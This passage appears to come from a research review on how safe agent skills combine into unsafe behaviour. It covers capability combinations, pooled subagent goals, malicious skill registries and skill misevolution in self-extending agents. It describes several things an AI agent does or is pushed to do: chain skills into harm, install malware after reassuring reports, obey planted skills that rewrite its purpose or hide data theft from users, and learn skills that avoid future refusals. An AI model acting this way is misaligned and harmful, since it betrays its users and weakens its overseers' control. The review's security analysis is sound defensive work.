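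Some of the paper's other theorems are less reliable. According to one, each added capability brings diminishing gains, but the three-capability example contradicts this. Adding s to an agent with no capabilities makes one new capability available, while adding it to an agent that already has r makes two available. According to another, deciding whether an unsafe set is minimal, meaning that removing any one capability would make it safe, is intractable in general. But one can check this quickly by removing each capability in turn and recomputing the closure.

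### An older result about connected systems

Spera notes that the basic phenomenon is not new. Computer security researchers found a subtler version in the 1980s while studying systems shared by people with high and low security clearances. Such a system has the property of non-interference if nothing the high-clearance users do affects what the low-clearance users see. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that connecting two systems that each have this property can produce a combined system that lacks it. The two systems are connected by a hookup, which *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) defines as a connection where each system can exchange messages with both the other system and the outside world.

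The problem comes from feedback, where something a system sends out can come back to it. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference survives composition when there is no feedback. These theorems concern formally specified systems and do not carry over directly to language models, but an agent's loop has plenty of feedback. One skill's output enters the context, affects how the agent uses a second skill, and may return to the first skill in a later call.

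Whether it is enough to check modules separately depends on which security property is checked. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described a property called restrictiveness, which a connected system has if all its parts have it. But Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, found that a form of non-interference enforced by several practical programming tools can fail when two programs that satisfy it run in parallel.

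McLean explains that non-interference is awkward because it depends on what else could have happened, which makes it a property of the whole set of a system's possible runs. A rule such as never sending a password is easier to handle because it can be checked one run at a time. A system in which any combination of high and low behaviour can occur satisfies non-interference trivially. Removing runs until low-clearance users always see what high-clearance users have just typed destroys non-interference, even though the system can do nothing new.

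The purchasing agent's preference for B resembles non-interference in this respect, because it shows only when the agent's orders are compared with those it would have placed otherwise. A leak of private files differs because it is a forbidden event within one run.

### How common are risky pairs?

Spera's theorem shows that risky combinations can exist, but not how common they are. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) estimated this for ClawHub using a measurement framework called SkillReact. They scanned the text and code of 1,520 skills for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network, handling credentials and starting other programs. They also drew up ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data, which together could allow data theft.

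The scanner found a forbidden combination in 869 of the individual skills. The other 651 passed and could form 651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs. The scanner flagged 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25%, because the two skills together had a forbidden combination that neither had alone. About 72% of the flagged pairs combined reading files with sending data.

The 22.25% figure greatly overstates the real risk. The scanner matched words as well as code, so a skill that advertised "no API keys needed" could count as one that handled credentials. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues sampled 200 hits, where a hit is one pair matched with one forbidden combination. Two language models assessed each hit before a human auditor made the final decision. After weighting by how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2% of hits were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). A pair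 can produce several hits, so this is not the percentage of risky pairs. They estimate that roughly 4% of all pairs are risky, assuming that each pair's hits are either all real or all false.

Even a 4% rate of risky pairs would matter to someone who installs many skills. Ten skills make 45 pairs, so a user who picked ten of the 651 at random would have nearly two risky pairs on average. People do not choose skills at random, so the true number could be higher or lower.

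The audit has some weaknesses. Its only auditor could see both models' verdicts and never overruled them on the 159 hits where they agreed. The most common combination, file reading plus sending data, accounts for 43% of the weight, but its estimate rests on only two real risks among twenty sampled hits. A risk counted as "real" if both capabilities were present and harm was plausible, so the audit doesn't show whether an agent would actually cause the harm.

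### Do agents use the combinations?

Wang and colleagues tested this by installing two skills that together covered the necessary capabilities, then directly asking models to download a program from an outside address and run it. In nine trials per model, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands for the whole sequence every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted only the download in eight trials and refused in the other.

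They then kept the request the same and varied the installed skills, using six models from other companies and three runs per model.

| Installed skills | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| The other skill from the pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often when they had no skills, so the risky pair did not make them more likely to comply. This implies that the combination of modules determines what an agent can do, while the base model determines whether it does it.

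The experiment supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. The models in the table had no tools and could only write a reply, so the skills did not change what they could do. The Claude models had tools, including a command line that would have let them download and run a program without either skill. A pair of skills may add little to what an agent with such broad built-in tools can already do. The request was also openly suspicious, and a user who asks for something harmful has not had their goal substituted, whether or not the agent complies.

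Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, used requests that sounded more ordinary. Their benchmark, SCR-Bench, covers three ways in which one skill's output can lead to harm at a later step, all in a simulated environment:

- In capability flow, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. A read-only skill might list user accounts, for example, and a second skill might then change the permissions on one of them.
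- In trust transfer, a skill that reviews security gives a reassuring report, and the agent goes on to install something harmful.
- In authorisation confusion, the agent treats advice or findings from one skill as if someone had approved a risky action.

The table gives results for the five models that took all three tests. The capability-flow column shows how often an agent with both skills caused the harm when the request did not tell it to chain them. The other columns compare each model's behaviour without and with the reassuring report or the advice.

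| Model | Capability flow | Harmful installations | Risky approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 0% → 100% | 8.7% → 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 0% → 25.2% | 2.0% → 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 0% → 96.5% | 9.5% → 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0% | 5.5% → 97.8% | 10.0% → 35.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 0% → 100% | 19.4% → 47.3% |

Models differ greatly, which fits the idea that the base model determines whether a combination is used. But a model that resists one mechanism may not resist another. Claude Opus 4.5 never completed a harmful chain in the capability-flow test shown here, yet it installed the harmful item in all 401 trials after a reassuring report. Newer models have replaced all five models, so the pattern is more useful than the rankings.

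In the capability-flow test, the nine models averaged a 33.6% success rate when given both skills and an ordinary request. Telling the agent to use one skill's finding in the other raised the rate only to 35.9%, so the models that chained the skills mostly did so without being told. With only one skill, the rate was 0% or 1.4%, depending on the skill. This contrast is partly due to the scoring, because a trial counted as a success only if the agent found a target and then changed that same target, which a read-only skill cannot do by itself.

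The other tests also need careful interpretation. In the trust transfer test, the agent installed an item that was itself harmful, so the test shows how a safe module can let in an unsafe one rather than how safe modules become unsafe together. In the authorisation confusion test, the average rate of risky approvals among ten models rose from 15.7% with unrelated context to 34.0% with a skill's advice. But the rate was already 27.0% when the context described a related task without any skill's advice, so more than half of the rise did not require a combination of skills.

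Xie and colleagues write the risk of a particular sequence of skills as a × q, where a is the probability that the agent follows the sequence and q is the probability that harm results if it does. They also give a rough formula for how risk grows with the number of possible sequences. If there are N sequences with an average risk of r, the chance that at least one causes harm is

1 − (1 − r)^N.

Twenty skills allow 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs. If each pair had a one-in-a-thousand risk of failure, the formula, which assumes that failures are independent, would give a 32% chance of at least one. Real failures probably aren't independent, because the same base model makes every decision, and Xie and colleagues don't claim that they are. Depending on how cautious that model is, the agent may follow many of the risky sequences or almost none.

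### Goals that diverge inside one agent

The parts discussed so far differ in what they can do, but parts can also differ in purpose. This creates a problem that *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls subsystem alignment: how to build an agent whose parts do not work against each other or pursue goals the whole agent does not have. The paper points out that an agent made of parts may have adversaries inside it as well as outside.

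Modules that are each safe can make an unsafe agent without anyone intending it. Large tasks often have to be split into smaller ones, and a part that handles a smaller task can neglect the larger one. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent designed to build houses should not create a subagent that cares only about stairs. The subagent should care about stairs as part of a house, but giving it the whole goal of building a house would defeat the purpose of dividing the work.

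It is also hard to ask a part to do a job without rewarding it for only appearing to do it. If the purchasing agent judges a supplier-vetting subagent by how convincing its reports are, its effective objective may become writing convincing reports. Demski and Garrabrant add that a design should not depend on the parts being about equally capable. A main agent that relies on catching its subagent's mistakes could fail when someone upgrades the subagent to a stronger model.

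They are fairly optimistic about parts that people design entirely by hand, and more worried about parts that emerge when a machine searches through many possible solutions. Modules from a registry fall somewhere in between, because people designed each one for a separate product, but nobody designed the combination.

Suppose the purchasing agent has two sensible skills. One favours suppliers with long records of punctual delivery, and the other concentrates orders on fewer suppliers to obtain volume discounts. If supplier B wins a few early orders, the second skill sends it more. These orders lengthen B's delivery record, so the first skill rates B more highly, and B wins still more orders. After a year, "send close calls to B" may predict the agent's choices better than "find the best supplier" does, although neither skill's author had heard of B. The company may want this result if the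 discounts are large enough. Otherwise, the agent's effective objective has changed even though no module was compromised.

### Adding up preferences

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a mathematical model of how the parts' preferences combine. They represent each part of an agent, or subagent, as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. The whole agent is a weighted logarithmic pool of these distributions:

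P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Here P₁(o) is the probability the first subagent assigns to outcome o, and β₁ is that subagent's weight. The weights add up to 1, and Z is the number that makes the final probabilities add up to 1.

Combining preferences by multiplying probabilities matches the last step of a language model's calculation. The model gives every possible next token a score, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. Taking a weighted average of two models' scores before exponentiating gives exactly the logarithmic pool of their probabilities.

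To apply the formula to the purchasing agent, suppose that under its main goal alone it would choose suppliers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A module strongly favours B, with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, but its weight is only 0.2, while the main goal's is 0.8.

| Supplier | Main goal | Module | Main goal^0.8 × module^0.2 | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.315 | 0.36 |
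| B | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.470 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.087 | 0.10 |

The products in the fourth column add up to about 0.873, and dividing each by this total gives the pool. The agent's most likely choice moves from A to B, although the main goal has four times the module's weight.

A weight of just over 7% would have been enough to put B ahead. The module needs so little weight because the main goal gives A and B similar probabilities. If the main goal's probabilities had been 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the module would have needed a weight of about 30%. Like the table-making skill, a module with a small influence can therefore determine close decisions without changing clear ones.

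The same arithmetic shows how modules that pass individual tests can together change the agent's choice. Take two mild modules, each with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and a weight of 0.2. With one installed, the pool gives A 0.46 and B 0.42, so A remains the most likely choice. With both installed, the main goal's weight falls to 0.6, and the pool gives A 0.42 and B 0.45. A tester who adds each module separately and records the agent's top choice will see no change, yet the agent with both modules prefers B. This result is similar to Spera's result about capabilities, but it concerns goals and can occur without a rule that has two requirements, as long as the decision is close and both modules shift the probabilities slightly toward the same option.

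### When every part can benefit

Lee and colleagues also ask when subagents are better off in a pool than on their own. They measure a subagent's welfare by the average logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes that occur. A subagent benefits if its welfare is higher under the pool's choices than under its own. They derive several possibility and impossibility results from this definition.

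With only two outcomes, two subagents with different preferences cannot both benefit from pooling. The pool always gives outcome A a probability between the two subagents' own probabilities. The subagent with the lower probability benefits from the increase only if it favours A, which means its own probability for A is above one half. The subagent with the higher probability benefits from the decrease only if its own probability for A is below one half. These conditions cannot both hold, because the lower probability would have to exceed the higher one.

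With three or more outcomes, every subagent can benefit from pooling. Suppose one subagent gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.80, 0.01 and 0.19. With equal weights, their pool is about 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Each subagent's welfare rises from −0.54 to −0.51. Both prefer A but disagree about the second choice, so pooling makes A more likely.

Averaging the subagents' probabilities, known as linear pooling, can never produce this kind of unanimous gain. It makes the outcome at least as uncertain as the subagents' own choices on average, and it exposes each subagent to outcomes it rates as unlikely. Both effects lower welfare on this measure, so at least one subagent must lose if another gains. Even with logarithmic pooling, some groups have no set of positive weights that makes every member better off. Lee and colleagues also show that a subagent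 can gain from joining a pool while one of its own parts loses.

These results measure harmony among the parts, which is different from safety. Two modules that both favour B may benefit from being together while the company loses money. A loss of welfare also doesn't keep a compromised module out. In the first example, the module's welfare would be −0.39 if it controlled every choice, and it is −1.44 in the pool, so by Lee and colleagues' definition it does not benefit from joining. But its welfare would be −1.84 if the agent followed only the main goal. Someone who wants to sell more of B's chairs would otherwise have no influence on the agent, so for them the module is well worth publishing.

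### How far real agents fit the pool

The model is an exact fit when a builder combines several models by averaging their final scores. Most assembled agents do not work this way. A skill's text affects the calculation from the first layer onwards, and adapters usually change weights deep inside the model, where effects do not simply add up. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* that merged models can also be misaligned even when every contributing model is safe on its own.

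The model is easy to fit after the event. For any two sets of probabilities, one before and one after adding a module, and for any weight chosen in advance, some distribution for the module turns the first set into the second. Lee and colleagues likewise prove that one can split any agent into as many different subagents as one likes, but they caution that these subagents need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model. A good fit to past orders is therefore no evidence that the agent contains a part that favors B.

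A better test is whether preferences and weights measured in one situation predict behaviour in another. The capability-flow results allow a rough version of this test. If each skill has a fixed preference and a fixed weight, its effect on the log-odds of a harmful outcome should be the same whatever else is installed. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate of harm was 0% with no skills and 0% with only the skill that finds targets. If that skill changes nothing, adding it to the skill that acts should also change nothing. The rate was 1.5% with the acting skill alone and 91.5% with both.

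A rate of 0% could hide a change in very small odds, so this does not precisely refute the model. But it makes sense that the model fails here, because pooling describes a choice among outcomes that are already available, and the skill that finds targets adds a new one. Predicting what an assembled agent will do therefore requires something like Spera's closure to work out what the agent can do, and something like a pool to estimate which of those things it will choose.

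The weight an agent gives each module's goal also depends on the base model. The same kind of reassuring report led Claude Opus 4.6 to make a harmful installation in about a quarter of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in all of them. A registry therefore could not measure a skill's influence once and publish a figure that applies to every model. Some models barely blend conflicting goals. GPT-5.1, for example, consistently chose its standing instructions over a contradictory user message, which is closer to ranking goals than to taking a weighted average of them.

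Lee and colleagues' model also covers only a single choice, while an agent works through many steps. If a skill drops supplier A from the shortlist, the agent never compares A with B. The model also uses one distribution for both beliefs and preferences, so it does not distinguish a tool server that falsely reports that B is reliable from a skill that favors B. Both may lead to the same orders, but correcting the false report requires better data, while correcting the skill's preference requires different instructions.

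## Has this happened to agents in use?

Public registries have carried skills written to change an agent's goals, and anyone could install them. They are a small share of the malicious skills researchers have collected, most of which deliver ordinary malware. There is good evidence that people have attempted goal substitution but very little about whether it worked, because the analyses of these skills don't compare what a real agent did with and without them.

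### The ClawHub campaign

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own machines, and ClawHub is its skill registry. According to OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto*, attackers published 28 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January 2026 and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. The attackers disguised the skills as cryptocurrency trading tools.

*ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), by the security company Koi, describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 to a single campaign, ClawHavoc. The skills looked professional, but their instructions called for a helper program that was malware. On Windows, it could record keystrokes. On a Mac, it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data, files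 and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The disguises included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's name.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills. The registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from 12% to less than 8%. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* later reported that at least 1,184 malicious skills had appeared on ClawHub at some point, 677 of them from one account.

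Other audits of ClawHub produced much lower figures. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, and *ClawdPwned* identified 49 likely ones among 2,556, about 1.9% in each case. Part of the gap comes from method, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted only skills they had confirmed by hand and did not have time to review everything their tools had flagged.

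### A survey of 98,380 skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, examined two other registries in January 2026. They searched 98,380 skills for suspicious code and instructions, then ran each of the 4,287 they flagged in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords and keys. In these tests, 762 skills showed at least one warning sign, such as sending the fake credentials to an outside address. Two researchers reviewed them and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the 98,380. One actor had produced 85 of the 157 from a template, imitating a different brand each time.

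Liu and colleagues distinguished two main strategies. "Data Thieves", which made up 70.1% of the confirmed skills, downloaded and ran outside code but did not try to override the agent's instructions. "Agent Hijackers", which made up 10.2%, tried to override the instructions but did not download and run outside code. Liu and colleagues describe the hijackers' aim as control rather than theft, but some of their examples involve both. One email skill contained instructions to copy messages to the attacker and not tell the user. An agent that follows those instructions has acquired a second goal, which is to steal data.

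### The skills with 1.7 million installs

The largest reported number of installs comes from Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. In July 2026, an attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a nearly identical name. The copy included Paperclip's skills, which appeared on Vercel's registry, skills.sh, on 5 July. The skills were harmless at first, but on 11 July the attacker added setup instructions for agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and keys. By 2 August, when Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills and their source code, the install counters totaled more than 1.7 million.

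TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported this in its headline as 1.7 million downloads. Zenity Labs does not know how many victims there were, but the number could be far lower, because the total combines the counters of several skills, which record installs rather than separate users. Individual counters repeatedly stood near 300,000. This may be because people or automated systems usually installed about six of the skills together. If so, there were closer to 300,000 separate installations, some of them probably repeats by the same user.

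Some of the installs also happened before the skills became malicious. Even after 11 July, installing a skill did not necessarily cause harm, because the agent was supposed to open the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download figures, so a high count does not prove that a skill is popular.

The count does show that the skills looked popular, which probably attracted more users. The malicious versions also lasted about three weeks, whereas security researchers caught two Python packages with similar malware from the same attacker within hours, one within two hours and the other within one. But the Paperclip skills were designed to steal credentials, so they are evidence of how widely a malicious skill can spread, not of goal substitution.

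### Twelve skills out of 703

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on what malicious skills do. They collected 703 malicious skills that 50 accounts had published on ClawHub, and two security researchers read and labelled each one.

Of these skills, 609 (86.6%) delivered malware, usually by asking the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, as in ClawHavoc. Most of the others stole credentials or data, or tried to gain extra permissions on the computer. Two accounts had supplied 569 (81%) of the skills in the collection. About a third of the collection targeted cryptocurrency.

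Only twelve skills (1.7%) targeted the agent's own identity, goals or instructions. Guo and colleagues labelled five of them goal hijacking, which they define as covertly redirecting the agent's task. Of the other seven, three tried to override other instructions, two replaced the agent's identity, one tried to bypass safety rules, and one put biased or false content into the agent's output.

These labels do not match latent goal substitution exactly. One of the override skills, supposedly for building mobile apps, restricted the agent to a fixed reply and forbade it to explain anything. This changes the agent's behaviour without clearly giving it a new goal. But the table-making skill that favours supplier B might count as biased content rather than goal hijacking.

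The share of skills that attack the agent itself also depends on what researchers count.

| Collection | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 76 skills, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Any use of prompt injection | 91% |
| 157 skills, Liu and colleagues | Overriding instructions without running outside code | 10.2% |
| 703 skills, Guo and colleagues | Behaviour aimed at the agent itself | 1.7% |
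| The same 703 skills | Goal hijacking | 0.7% |

The 91% figure is so high because attackers often use prompt injection just to deliver malware. All 76 skills in that collection also contained malicious code, and the injected text could lead the agent to accept it.

The smaller percentages depend heavily on a few prolific publishers. Without the two largest accounts, 134 skills remain in Guo and colleagues' collection. If all twelve skills that targeted the agent came from other accounts, they make up 9% of the remainder. Removing the largest actor's 85 skills from Liu and colleagues' data leaves 72. At least 83 of the 85 ran outside code, so at most two could have been Agent Hijackers. The remaining 72 therefore include 14 to 16 hijackers, or about a fifth. Because one malware campaign can publish hundreds of near-copies, attempts to take control of an agent are more common among attackers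 than among uploaded files.

### Project Exodus

Two of the twelve skills, moltbookagent and publish-dist, both from the same ClawHub account, come closest to an open attempt to replace an agent's goal. Guo and colleagues found that the skills' instructions described the agent as a sovereign being that expands and evolves. A helper script looked for the sentence that stated the agent's purpose and replaced it with one about serving a named figure and advancing "Project Exodus". The script also added orders to collect other agents' standing instructions and spread the project to them.

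Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had included both skills among their 76 confirmed cases in February 2026, when people could still install them. They wrote that moltbookagent took "no malicious action per se" and that publish-dist was similar. But they found that moltbookagent added hidden characters to everything the agent wrote and tried to persuade the agent to abandon its safety rules.

Neither analysis gives evidence that the skills worked, and neither reports an agent that adopted the new purpose or recruited another agent. Guo and colleagues ran the malicious skills they generated themselves in a live agent, but they confirmed the ones from ClawHub by reading their code and instructions. A model may not follow an edited statement of the agent's purpose, especially if other instructions still describe the user's task. It is also unknown how many people ran either skill.

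The skills weren't especially secretive, either. ClawKit's *Moltbookagent*, listed on a third-party site, advertised "digital dominance", automated social engineering and the ability to import new capabilities from ClawHub. Someone who installed the skill after reading this may have wanted an aggressive agent, though probably not one that served the skill's author. The listing also showed 1,217 stars and no views, so its figures are no guide to how many people used the skill.

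### Financial advice that pays the publisher

A less dramatic skill is closer to the purchasing example. After the first wave of attacks, ClawHub began screening skills automatically. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the registry between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. Three distributed malware, and the other two made money through their instructions to the agent.

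One of these, money-radar, offered to compare banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from a server that the publisher controlled. It also always had to use the referral links in that list, which credited the referrer. The publisher could change the agent's recommendations at any time by editing the list, without touching the installed skill.

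If an agent followed these instructions, the goal "recommend products that pay the publisher" could predict its advice better than "find the best product for the user". But many comparison websites also earn commissions, so the referral links alone do not prove that the advice was bad. We lack a comparison of the same agent's recommendations with and without the skill, so it may have chosen the same products anyway, with the skill only adding a commission.

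The other skill, letssendit, told agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. According to Unit 42, the operator would use the money to launch a new token and buy some at the lowest price before giving any to the agents. Once the token was on public sale, outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand, letting the operator sell at a profit. This resembles goal substitution if users thought their agents were investing for them. Users who knowingly joined a speculative token launch had given their agents part of that goal, even if they did not know the operator would buy first.

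### Is goal substitution rare or undercounted?

There may be few cases because theft pays better. A stolen wallet gives an attacker money immediately, and rented malware works the same way on every computer it infects. Changing an agent's goal is less reliable because the model has to follow the new instructions, and the attacker may earn only a small amount from each decision.

Guo and colleagues' experiments support the point about reliability. The researchers used a language model to write malicious skills and tested them in a coding agent. The attack worked for 139 of 151 skills that delivered malware through code (92.1%), but for only 126 of 183 that tried to hijack the agent's goal (68.9%). The second figure probably overstates how often the goal changed, because the researchers counted attacks written as instructions as successful even when the agent noticed and refused them.

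But money-radar shows why theft may not always be more profitable. Referral commissions can continue for as long as people use a skill, and a satisfied user has no reason to report it. None of the studies compares attackers' earnings from the two methods, so the claim that theft pays better is still only a reasonable guess.

The other explanation is that researchers miss most cases. Guo and colleagues began with public reports of malicious skills, then searched for others from the same accounts or with similar tags and topics. This is a sensible way to collect known malware, but it tends to find more of what security companies already report. People who lose their savings are likely to complain, while people who get slightly biased advice may never notice. The 1.7% figure therefore applies only to the collection and is not an estimate for ClawHub as a whole.

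Liu and colleagues started with a much broader set of skills, but their method also favoured attacks with visible technical effects. Human reviewers saw a skill only if it showed a warning sign while running, such as unexpected network traffic or attempts to gain extra permissions. The table-making skill would have shown none of these. Guo and colleagues note that attacks that work through instructions alone leave no trace in the computer's record of system activity, and most of the scanners they tested were worse at detecting them.

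Liu and colleagues consider their 157 confirmed skills a lower bound. They reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and judged that 1.9% were attacks that would have needed several sessions to appear. At that rate, the test missed roughly 80 such attacks among all 4,130. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not activated during the one-minute test. Those skills may not all be malicious, but the test could not show how they would behave under other conditions.

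Both explanations are probably partly right. Theft is easy, which helps explain why malware fills the collections, but these studies would have missed many cases of subtle goal substitution even if it were common. The studies also cover only skills. Liu and colleagues excluded tool servers and private skills, and none of the collections includes memories or adapters.

### What data would settle the question

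The most useful evidence would come from running the with-and-without test on a random sample of skills. If researchers tested 3,000 skills and found no substitution, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of skills cause it, provided that the test reliably detects it. A second sample, weighted towards widely used skills, would better reflect what users encounter.

Detecting a modest preference would take many runs of each skill. If supplier B normally wins half of close decisions and a skill raises that to 60%, researchers would need nearly 400 decisions in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Liu and colleagues ran each skill three to five times, which can reveal that a skill steals passwords but is too few to detect a preference this small.

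Records from companies that use agents could show whether the same thing happens outside a test. They would need to include when each skill was installed, which version the agent used and what it chose before and after. Registries could help by publishing the number of separate users for each version. Those figures would have clarified how many people installed the Paperclip skills after they became malicious.

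Comparing referral payments with stolen funds would test more directly whether theft pays better, as would tracking changes over time. If attackers avoid goal substitution mainly because theft is easier, goal substitution should become more common as registries get better at blocking malware. Unit 42 found money-radar and letssendit after ClawHub had introduced screening, but two skills are too few to establish a trend.

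## What changes when an agent writes and keeps its own skills?

Registries can screen a skill only if somebody publishes it. A self-extending agent, which writes, installs or revises its own modules, turns its past work into skills that no registry screens. Suppose the purchasing agent writes a new skill based on a month of orders that it placed with the table-making skill installed. The new skill may include "for close offers, choose B" and, like a tainted memory, it would remain after the original skill was removed.

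### The loop

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop for an agent that plays Minecraft. GPT-4, whose weights never change, proposes a task, writes a short program for it and runs the program in the game. It then revises the program in response to errors and to what happened in the game. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task succeeded. If it did, the agent stores the program in a library, indexed by a description of what the program does. For each later task, the agent retrieves the five programs whose descriptions fit best and can build new programs out of them.

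Voyager found 3.3 times as many kinds of items as earlier agents. Its skill library also helped another agent, AutoGPT, with tasks that AutoGPT had always failed. Before storing a program, Voyager checks only whether it worked, which is enough in Minecraft because a bad program there can't leak anyone's files.

Agents in 2026 apply the same loop to office work and programming. They differ in what prompts them to write a skill and in which skills they load later. The table describes six methods as Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) configured them for *Practice Makes Unsafe*, the most detailed study of how the loop goes wrong.

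| Method | When it writes or revises a skill | What the agent sees in a later task |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSkill | After a task that the agent failed or refused | Every skill in the library |
| SkillClaw | After any session that seems to hold a lesson | The six skills with the best record |
| AutoSkill | After any session that seems to hold a lesson | Up to five skills that match the task |
| SkillsVote | After a successful task | Up to five skills that match the task |
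| SkillOpt | When an edit raises the score on replayed tasks | One document with all the advice |
| Hermes Agent's built-in method | After a background review of recent work | A list of skills, which it opens as needed |

Agents do not always write good skills for themselves. In a benchmark that Jiang and colleagues cite, self-written skills lowered agents' success rate by 1.3 percentage points.

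### Three gates between a bad task and later harm

Mao and colleagues study a failure they call skill misevolution, which requires three steps. The agent writes an unsafe procedure into a skill, retrieves that skill during a later task, and causes harm by following it.

One of their cases involves a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer takes a certain step, such as switching to another version of the code. A user asks the agent to write a hook that sends local configuration files, which can contain passwords, to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard. The agent complies whether or not it keeps a skill library. In a later session, someone asks only for the standard hooks on a fresh copy of the project. An agent with the saved skill does the requested work and also writes a hook that sends the files to the outside address, while an agent without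 the skill writes hooks that send nothing out.

Mao and colleagues keep only the skill library between tasks, to show that it carries the harm. Each task starts in a new container (an isolated computing environment) with a new conversation, and the test program discards the files and chat history afterwards. The benchmark has 525 tasks in 25 episodes of 21. Each episode alternates three malicious tasks with three related benign ones until the agent has done nine of each, and the agent updates its library after every three tasks. The last three tasks are benign and run in a new session, using only the final library. The same agents also run every task with no library updates, so this is a with-and-without test of the agent's own skills as the module.

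The episodes cover three ways in which a skill can lose the boundary between safe and unsafe work:

- The agent files an unsafe procedure under an ordinary name, such as "monitoring" or "setup". A later task uses the name in its ordinary sense, and the agent brings back the unsafe procedure (eight episodes).
- A job such as synchronising files is safe with some data or permissions and unsafe with others. The skill keeps the job and drops the limit (eight episodes).
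- The agent learns to collect, process and send data as one chain. A later task needs only part of the chain, and the agent completes the rest (nine episodes).

Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations, running five of the methods on each of four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) and the built-in method on Hermes. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. Creating skills also raised the share of benign tasks completed during learning in 15 combinations, so a company that chose a combination for its usefulness could easily pick a dangerous one.

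The rates are more informative than these counts. EvoSkill led to harm in 25.3% to 30.7% of new-session tasks, depending on the agent, and SkillOpt never did. SkillClaw on OpenClaw caused harm in one of 75 tasks, no more than OpenClaw did without skill writing. The first gate is easy to pass in this study because a skill counts as unsafe if it contains even a hedged or conditional unsafe step.

The setup favors the attacker, who supplies nine of each episode's 21 tasks but cannot see or edit the library. When Mao and colleagues replaced those nine with benign tasks, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. An attacker may need fewer than nine, since harm averaged 35.3% after three malicious tasks and 41.3% after nine in a follow-up with two of the combinations. But those figures are hard to reconcile with the main experiment. The follow-up found 16.0% harm before any learning,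 whereas agents without skill writing caused almost none in the main experiment. After the full schedule, Claude Code with AutoSkill caused harm in 34.7% of new-session tasks in the follow-up, compared with 16.0% in the main experiment.

Another limitation is that all four agents used the same base model, MiniMax-M2.7. The general problem also occurs with other models. In *EvoSkill Injection*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) fed malicious experience to AutoSkill agents built on five other models, and the rate of harmful responses rose from 6.5–7.9% to 15.8–29.6%.

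### Why selection for usefulness keeps the unsafe step

A library keeps or discards a skill as a whole. The hook skill contains several useful steps and one that leaks files. The leak does not make the requested task any less likely to succeed, and success counts in favour of the whole skill. A clean version would therefore have no scoring advantage, and often no clean version exists.

The definition of success can make this worse. In the benchmark, SkillsVote treats a completed malicious task as a success to learn from. EvoSkill learns from failures, and a refusal counts as one, so it tries to write a skill that prevents the next refusal. Mao and colleagues chose these settings to measure the problem. The settings fairly model a malicious user who rates the agent's work, but a company that scored its agent by other standards might see less harm.

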